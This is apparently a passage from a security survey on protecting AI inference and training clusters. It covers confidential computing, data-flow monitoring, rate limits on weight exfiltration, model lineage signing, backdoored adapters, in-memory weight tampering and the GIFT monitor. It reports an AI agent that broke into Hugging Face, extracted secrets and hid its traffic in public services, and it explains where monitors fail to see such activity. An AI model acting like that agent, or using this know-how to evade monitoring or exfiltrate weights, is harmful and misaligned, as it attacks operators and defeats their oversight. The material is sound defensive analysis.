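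Encrypted memory did not help, because SGLang has to read a prompt to process it. The intruder's code ran inside the same protected environment and could read whatever SGLang could. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI does not say whether the intruder did so.

Checking the attestation report again would probably not have exposed the intrusion. The report describes the software loaded at launch, which was what NEAR AI meant to run. Publishing the code lets customers confirm that they are using the right version, but somebody still has to find the flaws in it.

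From the inference server, the intruder also reached an internal system behind a discontinued chat service and downloaded account details for about 100 users. They also accessed 18 AI agents on an older system outside the protected environment and took chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' API keys were exposed in logs. Confidential computing does not limit which other machines a server can connect to, so a confidential server needs the same network rules and narrow credentials as any other server.

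NEAR AI replaced its credentials, took the chat service offline and patched SGLang on all its inference servers. It found no sign that the intruder had read the chat service's stored conversations. The company published this account on 9 November, one day after the exposure, so later findings could change it.

Dividing a protected environment into smaller parts can limit the damage when one part is compromised. Bodea and colleagues explain that all the code in a confidential virtual machine normally has the same privileges, so a compromised component can reach the others. Their system, Omega, uses privilege levels in AMD's processors to separate AI agents from the software that supervises them, which should stop a hijacked agent from taking over that software. A flaw in the model server would still expose the prompts it handles, because the server has to read them.

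### Which adversaries it stops

Confidential computing is most effective against an infrastructure operator who works through software. If the customer checks the attestation report before releasing any keys, administrators with full control of the hypervisor cannot read the customer's data, though they can still switch the machine off. An operator who opens the server and attaches a device can defeat the protection on current processors.

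It also stops another tenant who has broken into the hypervisor, if each tenant has a separate confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA supports several of these virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. But if many customers send prompts to the same model server, their prompts are all processed inside one protected environment, so a shared prefix cache can still leak information between customers.

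The effect on insiders depends on their employer. The provider's staff are in the same position as the provider. The customer's administrators may be able to log in to the protected machine or decide which software measurements qualify for the keys. In the arrangement that NVIDIA offers to AI labs with dedicated servers, the lab controls the whole host and its administrators remain trusted, so an employee trying to steal the lab's weights would face little extra difficulty.

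Confidential computing does less to stop outsiders than any other adversary. A request that exploits a flaw in the serving program enters the protected environment like any other request. The encryption can also hide the intruder's activity from the operator's monitoring tools.

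## What can monitoring of data flows reveal, and what does it miss?

Monitoring can reveal that data has gone to an unusual place, in an unusual amount or under an unusual identity. It often misses theft that looks like normal work, and most tools cannot show what happens inside GPU memory.

### Seven places to watch

An operator can record a data flow at several points. Kernel-level tracing, the fourth in the table, runs small monitoring programs in the core of a server's operating system.

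| Observation point | An event it can reveal | An event it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Storage access logs | A training job opens another team's checkpoint | What the job does with the checkpoint afterwards |
| Data and model lineage records | A released model depends on a corrupt dataset | A copy that someone makes outside the recorded process |
| Network flow records | A training server sends 16 GB to an unknown address | Whether those 16 GB were weights or something harmless |
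| Kernel-level tracing on hosts | A dataset worker starts a command shell | The contents of an RDMA transfer |
| DPUs | A server sends traffic that its own logs omit | A change to weights in GPU memory |
| API logs | Someone uses a customer's key from a new country | A request that reaches the model server without passing the gateway |
| Firmware checks | A network card runs altered firmware | An intruder who uses genuine firmware with a stolen password |

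Host tracing gives the most detail because it can show which program opened a file or a connection. But an intruder who controls the operating system can switch tracing off or feed it false information. A personal blog post, *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026), also reports that some rootkits (programs that hide an intruder) work through io_uring, a Linux feature that avoids the system calls many security tools watch.

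A DPU keeps recording traffic after an intruder takes over the host, though its records don't show which program on the host sent the data. Operators can also copy host logs immediately to a store where the host has no permission to delete them. The intruder can then stop new entries but can't erase the ones already copied, and a server that suddenly stops sending logs is worth investigating.

When a cluster uses caches, as Thomson Reuters's does, logs at the master store do not record reads from the cached copies.

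### One intrusion in four kinds of record

Elastic, which sells detection software, used public accounts of the July intrusion at Hugging Face to list the records in which each stage could have appeared. Hugging Face detected the intruder, an AI agent, with its own AI-assisted monitoring.

The agent first tried to get cloud credentials through the dataset worker, but failed because the worker could fetch data only from approved addresses. The agent then made the worker disclose local files, including secrets, and later run code. Host tracing can reveal when a worker starts a shell or a download tool, and dataset processing seldom requires either. The account name in the log doesn't help detect the attack, because the attacker's code runs under the worker's identity.

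The next stage left traces in the Kubernetes audit log. The agent used the worker's credential to check what it was allowed to do, then read stored secrets. The cloud provider's API log could show a similar identity check from an address that had never made one before. Elastic recommends reading these logs together with the host's. A single permission query is weak evidence of an intrusion, but it becomes much stronger evidence if the worker read its own credential file shortly before.

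Outgoing traffic was the hardest to judge. The agent exchanged commands and data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, and kept moving between them, so a list of known malicious addresses would have helped little. A better signal is a worker's first connection to a destination that similar workers never contact.

Elastic replayed the attack in its own product with mock data, so the exercise shows where to look but not whether an alert would have fired in time. The company also says it doesn't claim to cover everything the agent tried.

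### How fast a model can leave

Flow records contain no content, but they do contain volume, and models are large. The time to copy one is

time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second.

| Model | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 40 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 GB | About 2 minutes | 3.6 hours | 4.6 days |
| Large model, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | About 9 days | 289 days |

The last column shows the speed at which a busy model server produces text. A server that emits 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends 40 kB/s. If an operator limits that server to twice its normal output, an intruder who uses all of the spare capacity needs 4.6 days to copy the smaller model and most of a year to copy the larger one.

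Real traffic is bulkier than this. If the server sends each token in a separate message with 200 bytes of labels, normal output rises to 2 MB/s, and an intruder with that much spare capacity could send out 16 GB in 2.2 hours. An operator can therefore set a tighter limit by applying it to the bare tokens and having a gateway outside the boundary add the labels.

The intruder can also cut every time in the table to a quarter by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the model from 16 GB to 4 GB, usually with a modest loss of quality. Using several servers also shortens the transfer. Ten servers, each with 40 kB/s to spare, could together send the full 16 GB in about 11 hours, so the limit has to apply to their combined traffic.

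A limit also buys time for people to react. At 1 Gbit/s the smaller model is gone before anyone has opened the alert. At 10 Mbit/s, a team that cuts the connection after 15 minutes has lost 1.1 GB, or 7% of the file. To keep the loss below a fraction *f* of a model of size *S*, with a response time *T*, the operator needs

limit ≤ *f* × *S* ÷ *T*.

For 10% of the 16 GB model and a response within an hour, that comes to about 440 kB/s. If nobody checks alerts for 12 hours overnight, it falls to 37 kB/s, slightly less than the server needs for its answers. An operator with a model this small therefore has to either have someone check alerts overnight or have the connection cut automatically.

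### Where volume reveals little

No volume limit will catch a 100-byte API key leaving the system, because the key is only as large as 25 tokens of an answer and takes 2.5 milliseconds to send at 40 kB/s. The same is true of a single patient's record or a system password.

Small sets of weights can be transferred quickly even at 40 kB/s. Many companies customise a public model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour. A 50 MB adapter, which may contain everything the company added, would take 21 minutes to transfer at that rate. Some reinforcement-learning systems send compressed weight updates of roughly 200 MB between regions, and each would take less than an hour and a half.

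Busy data stores are a third weak spot. If a store sends out 1 TB on an ordinary day, the theft of 16 GB adds 1.6%, and ordinary traffic probably varies by more than that. For these stores, who reads the data and where it goes are more useful signals than the amount. Even these can look legitimate, as when an attacker read Uber's licence data with a vendor's valid credentials and triggered no alert.

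A monitor that detects only new outgoing connections also misses data sent in reply to an attacker's request, the method InferD's visitors tried.

### False alarms and slow responses

Attacks are rare compared with legitimate traffic, so even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms. If a cluster makes *n* harmless connections and *m* malicious ones, and a rule flags a fraction *f* of the first and *d* of the second, the share of alerts that are real is

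*md* ÷ (*md* + *nf*).

On a network with a million harmless connections and ten malicious ones a day, a rule that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. At three minutes per alert, staff would need about 50 hours to check one day's alerts. Reducing the false alarms tenfold would cut this to about five and a half hours, but 92% of the alerts would still be false.

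Elastic suggests tuning alerts to each machine's role. A build server installs packages all day, so an alert for each installation isn't useful, but the same event on a dataset worker deserves attention. Elastic advises against silencing alerts about credential collection or unusual destinations, even when an approved AI agent triggers them. Decoy credentials, like those InferD planted, cause very few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them.

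AI attackers make the volume worse. The one at Hugging Face performed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of more than two a minute. If one action in 100 had raised an alert, examining the 176 alerts at half an hour each would have taken 88 hours, nearly as long as the attack. Elastic, which sells AI agents for this work, reports that they cut the time its own security team spends on an alert from 30 minutes to under three. At that rate, the 176 alerts would take about nine hours. But an AI that reads alerts also reads text the attacker wrote, so it needs protection from instructions hidden there.

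Automatic blocking cuts response time to seconds, but a false alarm that stops a training run leaves thousands of expensive GPUs idle. It makes more sense to automate steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing an outgoing transfer, which does little harm if the transfer turns out to be a scheduled backup.

### From a deployed model back to its data

Flow records describe where data went. Lineage records describe what became of it: which datasets, code and earlier models produced a given set of weights. To make such a record hard to falsify, an operator can use cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. A signed chain might work like this:

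1. The ingestion service hashes each file in a finished dataset and signs the list with its private key.
2. The training service records the hash of that list, along with those of the code, the settings and the starting model. When training ends, it adds the hash of the finished weights and signs the whole record.
3. Someone approves the model for release and signs the approval.
4. The inference server hashes the weights it is about to load, compares the result with the record and checks the signatures.

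In short, the training record is

Sign(hash of weights, hash of data list, hash of code, hash of starting model).

Anyone with the matching public keys can start from a deployed model and work back to its data.

NVIDIA signs the models in NGC, its online catalogue, so customers can confirm who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers only publication, the last step. To trace a model to its training data, a customer also needs records of the earlier steps, which many publishers don't release.

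A valid signature does not show that the data was sound. If someone plants misleading text on a website before the ingestion service collects it, the service hashes it along with everything else. All the later signatures will be valid, but they prove only that the model was trained on that text.

A signature on a training record doesn't prove that the record is true. An intruder who controls the training service can train on one dataset and sign a record that names another. Repeating the training to check would be expensive and often inconclusive, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time and produce slightly different weights. Attestation helps somewhat if the signing key is released only to approved training software.

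Models therefore need behavioural tests as well as signatures. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for finding backdoors in adapters before deployment. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If an adapter's publisher planted the backdoor, the signature will still be genuine. CrowdStrike sells security software, but the need for a separate test doesn't depend on its product.

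### Changes after the model has loaded

In the chain above, the inference server checks the weights once, when it loads them. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, demonstrated what can happen after that check. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the company's report on an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the model that produces the answers.

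Eclypsium remotely changed the weights of running models. Afterwards, one model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). Each attack can take less than a minute, and users notice nothing. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes another scenario from Eclypsium's report, in which a small change to a coding assistant leads it to write weaker security checks into other people's software.

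The attack has demanding preconditions. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker needs access to the server's DPU or to its baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer behind the management port, and certain protective settings must be off. The attacker can then read and change the server's memory from the DPU.

Ordinary file checks and host tracing miss this. The file on disk doesn't change, so its hash still matches. The host's operating system starts no new program and opens no new connection, so host tracing doesn't detect the compromise. In Eclypsium's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) says such a compromise can remain "outside the visibility of traditional security controls".

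Eclypsium has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a platform that checks whether firmware and hardware are authentic and unaltered. It also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025. NVIDIA announced its own security platform around the time of the report. According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this path. That is consistent with the attack's preconditions, which included some protections being off. Two independent hardware experts reviewed the work for CNN and found it credible. The demonstration is good evidence that the blind spot exists, but it doesn't show how many real clusters leave those protections off.

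#### Crude damage and careful edits

Other work supports the point that an attacker can corrupt a model in memory. In earlier Rowhammer research at the University of Toronto, flipping one bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% (Osborne, 2026, *AI's hidden attack surface*). The researchers called this "catastrophic brain damage" in the university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

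An operator can catch damage on that scale by regularly sending the model a few questions with known answers. A careful edit is much harder to find this way, because the model still correctly answers questions the edit doesn't target.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, made such an edit in a laboratory. A malicious software library changed a small part of a model's weights in GPU memory, and the model then gave a false answer on one subject. The saved copy of the model did not change. They traced the edit to the library using a sensor that links each program on the GPU to the code that requested it. Their employer, Stealthium, makes the sensor. They tested a very small model with a handful of questions, so their results are little evidence of how often the sensor would raise false alarms on a busy server. The library was a file on the server, so a simpler check against a list of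 approved software could also have exposed it before it ran.

Operators can also hash the weights again while the model is running. An inference server's weights should not change between releases, and a data-centre GPU that reads 3 TB of its memory per second can read 16 GB in about five milliseconds, so a check every minute would take almost none of the GPU's time. But the checking program needs protection from the intruder, who might otherwise falsify its result or restore the correct weights just before each check. The method also doesn't work for the KV cache, which has no fixed correct value, or for a model in training, whose weights change at every step.

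#### What firmware checks cover

A firmware check compares the low-level software on a device with a copy that the manufacturer has approved. It is most useful for components that other tools don't monitor. NVIDIA writes that baseboard management controllers (BMCs) often run outside traditional security monitoring, and that an intruder who takes one over can be difficult or impossible to detect. Its researchers found 18 flaws in BMC firmware.

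According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU's attestation covers the firmware on the card and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. A GPU can therefore pass attestation while taking commands from an altered driver, unless the operator verifies the driver separately through the CPU's attestation.

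### Following data inside the GPU

If a model server mixes up its users' text, one person's data can appear in another's answer without any unusual file, program or connection. This happened by accident in 2023, when a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI temporarily took the service offline.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, caused such a leak on purpose. They used a known flaw in older versions of vLLM to replace the function that finds each request's KV cache. Their version always returned the first request's cache, so the GPU ran only genuine programs but used the wrong data for the other requests. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model at the same moment, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!".

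GIFT, which the team published in August 2026, is meant to stop this with information flow tracking. It labels data by owner and checks that results derived from it reach only that owner. A small program called the monitor runs in its own virtual machine and has sole control of the GPUs. A request passes through five steps:

1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
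2. The serving software, such as vLLM, groups and schedules the encrypted tokens. It can do this without reading them, because it only decides which data goes where.
3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, places them in GPU memory and records who owns each region.
4. Before any program starts on the GPU, the monitor works out whose data the program would combine. If it would mix two users' data, the monitor refuses to run it.
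5. The monitor encrypts each answer with the key of its recorded owner and returns it.

In the attack on Alice and Bob, the GPU would have had to read Alice's cache to compute Bob's answer, so the monitor would have refused at step 4. If the serving software names the wrong owner for a prompt, the monitor tries the wrong key and the decryption fails.

#### Rules computed in advance

Tracking data flows on a GPU is hard to do quickly. An earlier system that followed data through every GPU instruction made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. Shi and colleagues noticed that the GPU programs in a model server are few and predictable, so they could work out beforehand how each one passes data from its inputs to its outputs.

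One such program adds a fixed list of model weights to every row of a table and sets negative results to zero. Each row belongs to one user. GIFT's rule for it has three parts: confirm that the list consists of model weights, look up the owner of each input row, and assign the same owner to the matching output row. For *B* rows of *H* numbers, following the program's seven relevant instructions would take

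7 × *B* × *H* operations,

while the rule takes 2*B* + 1. With 32 rows of 4,096 numbers, that is 917,504 operations against 65.

The monitor applies these rules on the server's CPU while the GPU is still running earlier programs, so the checks rarely cause a delay. It also controls the order in which programs access the same memory. Otherwise, one program could overwrite Alice's cache with Bob's data while another was reading it, and the ownership record would not match the data being read.

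Shi and colleagues also built GIFT-CC, which puts the monitor and the GPU under confidential computing to keep the provider out. These are the largest losses of throughput that they measured:

| System | DistServe | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT, on A800 GPUs | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| GIFT-CC, on one H100 | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The largest loss was 10.7%, for GIFT-CC with speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. Most of that loss comes from confidential computing, since GIFT-CC lost at most 2.1% compared with the same serving software in confidential mode.

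#### What GIFT leaves out

GIFT does not address side channels, such as response times that can reveal another customer's prompt through a shared cache. It also excludes denial of service and the correctness of answers. Shi and colleagues assume that users can recognise seriously wrong output, but the Eclypsium demonstration casts doubt on this, at least when the weights have been changed carefully.

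The researchers name three limitations. First, the serving software must not need to alter the text, which rules out any feature that edits prompts unless the monitor does the editing instead. Content filters have a similar problem because they cannot read the text they are meant to search. Second, some GPU programs are unavailable for analysis, for technical or legal reasons, so an operator has to estimate the rules for those programs by observing what they do, and may miss a flow. Third, writing each rule still takes some manual work. The team's library covers 29 families of GPU programs, enough for the common models, but every new kind of program needs another rule.

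The monitor is 5,600 lines long, compared with 3.6 million for vLLM and its dependencies, so it has far less code that could contain a flaw. But it still relies on NVIDIA's driver. Shi and colleagues call NVIDIA's GPU software relatively secure because they found no published flaws in it for a decade. That is hard to reconcile with the 98 flaws NVIDIA disclosed in its display driver in September.

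GIFT is also a system for inference. Training deliberately combines many people's data into one set of weights, so a rule that every result must have a single owner would stop training immediately.

### Monitoring a cluster that hides its data

The operator's monitoring tools usually run in the hypervisor or on attached devices. Confidential computing treats both as untrusted, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* explains, so it also blocks those tools. NVIDIA's confidential mode also disables GPU profiling, which records in detail how a program uses the chip, because those records could reveal information about the data. An operator who adopts this mode therefore loses visibility as well as the few per cent of speed measured in the Blackwell benchmark.

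The operator can still see how much encrypted data each machine sends, when and to which address, as well as storage requests and the number of API calls. Volume limits still work because they don't depend on reading the content. But the operator can no longer see activity inside the machine, such as a model server starting a shell or a library rewriting weights.

The customer can collect that evidence by running monitoring tools in the protected virtual machine. These tools then become part of the software that everyone has to trust, so the attestation report should include them. Their logs are also a risk, because they may contain prompts or keys that would leave the machine with them. Sending out only counts and alerts, and keeping the details encrypted for the customer, is safer. GIFT-CC similarly puts a small monitor that can read the data inside the protected environment and keeps large,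 changeable software outside, without access to the data.

The memory protection that blocks the operator's monitoring also obstructs some of the attacks that are hardest to detect. An intruder on a DPU should not be able to read protected memory or make a controlled change to it, the way Eclypsium did on an ordinary server. A company that rents its GPUs from a provider it doesn't fully trust will probably gain more from that protection than it loses in monitoring. The loss of visibility is harder to justify for a company that owns its cluster and mainly fears flaws in its own model server.

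Customers who use confidential machines have to set up evidence collection before an incident. On an ordinary server, the provider can copy a compromised machine's memory and give it to investigators. A copy of a confidential machine's memory is unreadable without a key, which the processor discards when the machine stops.

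## Does built-in security lead to fewer incidents than add-on controls?

Built-in security has sharply reduced some kinds of software flaw, but the evidence does not show whether AI clusters that rely on it suffer fewer incidents. The studies below cover phones, email servers and ordinary company networks rather than AI clusters, and several measure flaws or costs instead of break-ins.

### What a fair comparison needs

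A fair test would compare clusters that rely mainly on architecture with clusters that rely mainly on added products, in organisations with similar budgets, data and staff. This is hard to arrange because organisations choose their own controls, and one with the skill to redesign its network probably also patches its software sooner. Assigning designs at random could avoid the problem, but few operators would let a researcher decide how to build their cluster.

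A researcher comparing incident rates also has to know how exposed each cluster is. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of security controls, including one on companies that host many customers' websites. In that study, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and tens of security indicators together explained only another 3%. If AI clusters are similar, a study that ignored how many public services and tenants each cluster has would mostly measure differences in cluster size.

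Finally, the study has to count incidents rather than alerts or flaws. The number of alerts depends on how someone has tuned the monitoring tool, and counts of flaws depend on how hard people look and when the vendor releases its fixes. Arghire (2026) reported in *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Android's monthly updates fixed 25 flaws in October and more than 200 in November, but this doesn't mean that Android phones became eight times easier to break into.

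Incident counts can mislead because operators can only report the breaches they notice. Suppose 5% of clusters in both groups are breached each year. If operators with good monitoring notice 80% of breaches and the others notice 40%, the recorded rates are 4% and 2%, so the better-monitored clusters appear to be breached twice as often. Counting only incidents that operators can't miss, such as ransom demands, would avoid this bias but leave out quiet theft.

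### How many clusters would a study need?

Breaches are rare enough that even a perfectly fair comparison would need many clusters. Suppose 5% of clusters with add-on controls suffer a breach each year, and built-in security halves this to 2.5%. The number of clusters needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation is then

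n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.0244) ÷ 0.025² ≈ 900.

The whole study would therefore need about 1,800 clusters, and its result would depend on roughly 45 breaches in one group and 23 in the other. The number changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Yearly breach rates | Clusters needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 5% and 2.5% | About 900 |
| 1% and 0.5% | About 4,700 |
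| 5% and 4% | About 6,700 |

Following the same clusters for longer reduces the number needed. Over three years, yearly breach rates of 5% and 2.5% give a 14.3% and a 7.3% chance of at least one breach, so about 310 clusters per group would be enough. But operators replace software and rearrange networks in that time, so many clusters would no longer have the design they started with.

The formula also assumes that breaches are independent, although clusters often share suppliers. If each provider gives all its clusters the same design, the researcher has to multiply the sample by

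1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of clusters per provider and ρ is the correlation between their breaches. With ten clusters per provider and a correlation of 0.1, the 900 clusters become about 1,700.

Shared events also distort comparisons between years. Marathe (2026) reports in the trade publication The Insurer that US and Canadian clients of the insurance broker Marsh filed 29% fewer cyber claims in 2025 than in 2024. Marsh partly credited better security at its clients, but also noted that 2025 had no event on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage or the attack on the payments company Change Healthcare. A company that redesigned its network in January 2025 could easily have mistaken the absence of such an event for a benefit of the redesign.

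### Memory-safe code in Android

The clearest evidence for built-in security comes from switching programming languages. In a memory-safety flaw, a program reads or writes memory outside the area it should use, which can let an attacker run code. In C and C++, programmers must prevent these flaws themselves. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them. This protection doesn't depend on anyone watching alerts, and an intruder can't switch it off later.

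Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual industry figure is about 70%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall simply because other flaws became more common.

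Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. Vander Stoep calls this a more than thousandfold reduction. An estimate based on one flaw is uncertain, but the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval is about 5.6 flaws. That would be 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times fewer than in C and C++.

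Differences in staff skill distort this comparison less, because many of the same Google engineers write in both languages. But Rust code is newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to find its flaws. Google also invested in code analysis, sandboxing and patching over the years, so Rust may not account for all of the drop in the total.

Rust has also saved Google work. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review, and engineers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Built-in security therefore does not always take more work to maintain, although Google had to train its staff and wait years for the benefits to accumulate.

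The one flaw in Android's Rust code also supports having a second layer of protection. It was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads image files, and Google fixed it before any public release. Even if the flaw had reached phones, Android's hardened memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit. The allocator, which hands out memory to programs, surrounds some blocks with guard pages that no program may touch. A program that writes past the end of such a block crashes instead of silently corrupting other data. Phone makers can ship Android without this allocator, so it is closer to an add-on than Rust is.

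These figures count flaws, and Google does not report how many phones attackers broke into. Fewer flaws should mean fewer ways in, but an attacker needs only one. The lesson also applies only to some parts of an AI cluster. GPU drivers are an obvious candidate, and Google is developing one in Rust with the chip designer Arm and the software company Collabora. But the main incidents at AI companies all involved stolen credentials, and writing software in Rust does not prevent an attacker from using a stolen key that is still valid.

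### Insurance claims

Insurers and brokers know which of their customers suffered losses, so their data is closer to a count of incidents. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by Marsh's parent company, combined clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US cyber claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the company calculated

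signal strength = chance of a claim without the control ÷ chance of a claim with it.

A value above 1 means that organisations with the control had fewer claims. The last column in the table is a judgement based on the definitions of architecture-level and add-on controls, not part of the study.

| Control | Signal strength | Organisations that had it | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | Architecture, where the settings remove access |
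| Central management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | Architecture |
| Advanced endpoint security (software that protects individual computers) | 2.23 | 82% | Add-on |
| A team that monitors security alerts | 2.19 | 88% | Add-on |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | Maintenance |
| Network intrusion detection or prevention | 1.67 | 88% | Add-on |

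The two highest values belong to the controls closest to architecture, but this is weaker evidence for built-in security than it seems. Hardening removes unnecessary services and weak default settings, but the question was whether the organisation had *tools* that enforce the settings. An administrator could remove those tools, so the control is partly an add-on.

The value for hardening also depends on very few organisations, because only 4% lacked it. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 40 organisations. If 2% of the organisations with hardening had a claim, a ratio of 5.58 would mean that four or five of those 40 did. Two fewer claims among the 40 would reduce the ratio to about 3. Marsh McLennan gives no margins of error for the values.

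Differences in competence can produce a high value on their own. Imagine 1,000 well-run organisations with a 2% chance of a claim and 1,000 badly run ones with an 8% chance. A completely useless product is popular with the first group, where 900 buy it, and less so with the second, where 500 do:

| | Organisations | Claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the product | 1,400 | 18 + 40 = 58 | 4.1% |
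| Without it | 600 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 7.0% |

The useless product has a signal strength of 1.7, about the same as intrusion detection. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately and warns that organisations tend to adopt them together, so multiplying the signal strengths would be misleading.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Woods and Seymour cite a Microsoft study in which it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%. But in the Marsh data, organisations that required MFA for all administrator access had slightly more claims than those that did not, with a value of 0.85. Only organisations that also required it for remote logins and for sensitive data had clearly fewer claims, with a combined value of 1.44. Attackers may use whichever login lacks the second check, or the organisations that adopt MFA first may be the ones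 attackers target most.

Woods and Seymour also describe a study in which organisations with MFA paid 69% of ransom demands, compared with 81% for those without it. MFA has no obvious effect on how well a company recovers once its files are encrypted, so the organisations that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

#### Quality of deployment

Marsh McLennan repeated its analysis two years later. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) again ranks hardening first, followed by endpoint detection, logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident planning. The version that Marsh McLennan distributed through Business Wire omits hardening and moves the other controls up, so that ranking contains no architecture-level control.

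By then, most organisations had the basic controls. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91% between the two studies, and the share with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Organisations still differed in how thoroughly they used their controls. Marsh McLennan found that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those falls compound, an organisation with full coverage is about 27% less likely to suffer a breach than one with a quarter of its machines covered. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that organisations did better still when they let the software block attacks rather than only report them.

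Organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Marsh McLennan suggests that rehearsals help indirectly, by exposing gaps that the organisations then close. Careful organisations may also rehearse more, in which case their general care could account for the difference.

#### Products, infrastructure and routine work

Woods and Seymour address built-in security more directly than Marsh does. They distinguish secure infrastructure, security products and security processes. They find the least evidence for buying any particular kind of product, and some evidence for choosing secure infrastructure. The best evidence supports two routine tasks: reducing the number of services an attacker can reach, and installing patches quickly.

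The review's closest comparison of two designs by incident count involves email servers. The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19% of customers who ran their own Microsoft Exchange server made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. Another insurer, Coalition, also found more claims among companies that ran their own Exchange servers. Cloud email could plausibly reduce incidents, because the provider patches the server and leaves attackers less to reach. But companies that run their own servers may also have older systems elsewhere, which could explain some of the extra claims. IBM also found that moving to the cloud was associated with higher costs per breach.

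None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Eleven came from industry, often from companies that sell insurance or security services. Woods and Seymour are affiliated with Coalition, whose data they use. They point out that their results do little to help sell security products, since an IT team can close unused services and install patches by following free public advice. But Coalition would benefit if its customers took that advice.

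### What breach costs can and cannot measure

IBM's annual breach study covers only organisations that have had a breach, so it cannot show how to avoid one. For the latest edition, which IBM (2026) sponsored, the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. A company whose design had prevented every breach would not be in the sample.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) links both add-on and built-in security to lower breach costs, a useful measure because many controls aim to limit damage. The average breach cost $4.99 million. At organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security, the average was $1.93 million lower than at those that used none, and most such tools are add-ons. But in a ranking of 30 factors, the largest saving, $253,805, came from DevSecOps, the practice of including security in everyday software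 development. Cycode, which sells DevSecOps tools, reports that ranking.

These figures seem to conflict, because AI and automation are also among the 30 factors, where they save less than $253,805. The figures probably differ because the two calculations compare different groups. The larger figure compares organisations at opposite extremes, which probably also differ in size, budget and skill. An estimated saving of nearly $2 million can shrink by a factor of seven or more under another method, which is a reason not to base a purchase on either number.

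More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), so attackers often came in through the surrounding systems, as they did at Fireworks and the LiteLLM gateway. Joos (2026) reports that, in the same study, 92% of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems. This would be a strong warning sign if the share were much lower, say 50%, among companies without an incident, but not if it were also 92%. The study cannot provide that comparison because its sample contains only victims of breaches.

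### Judging past incidents

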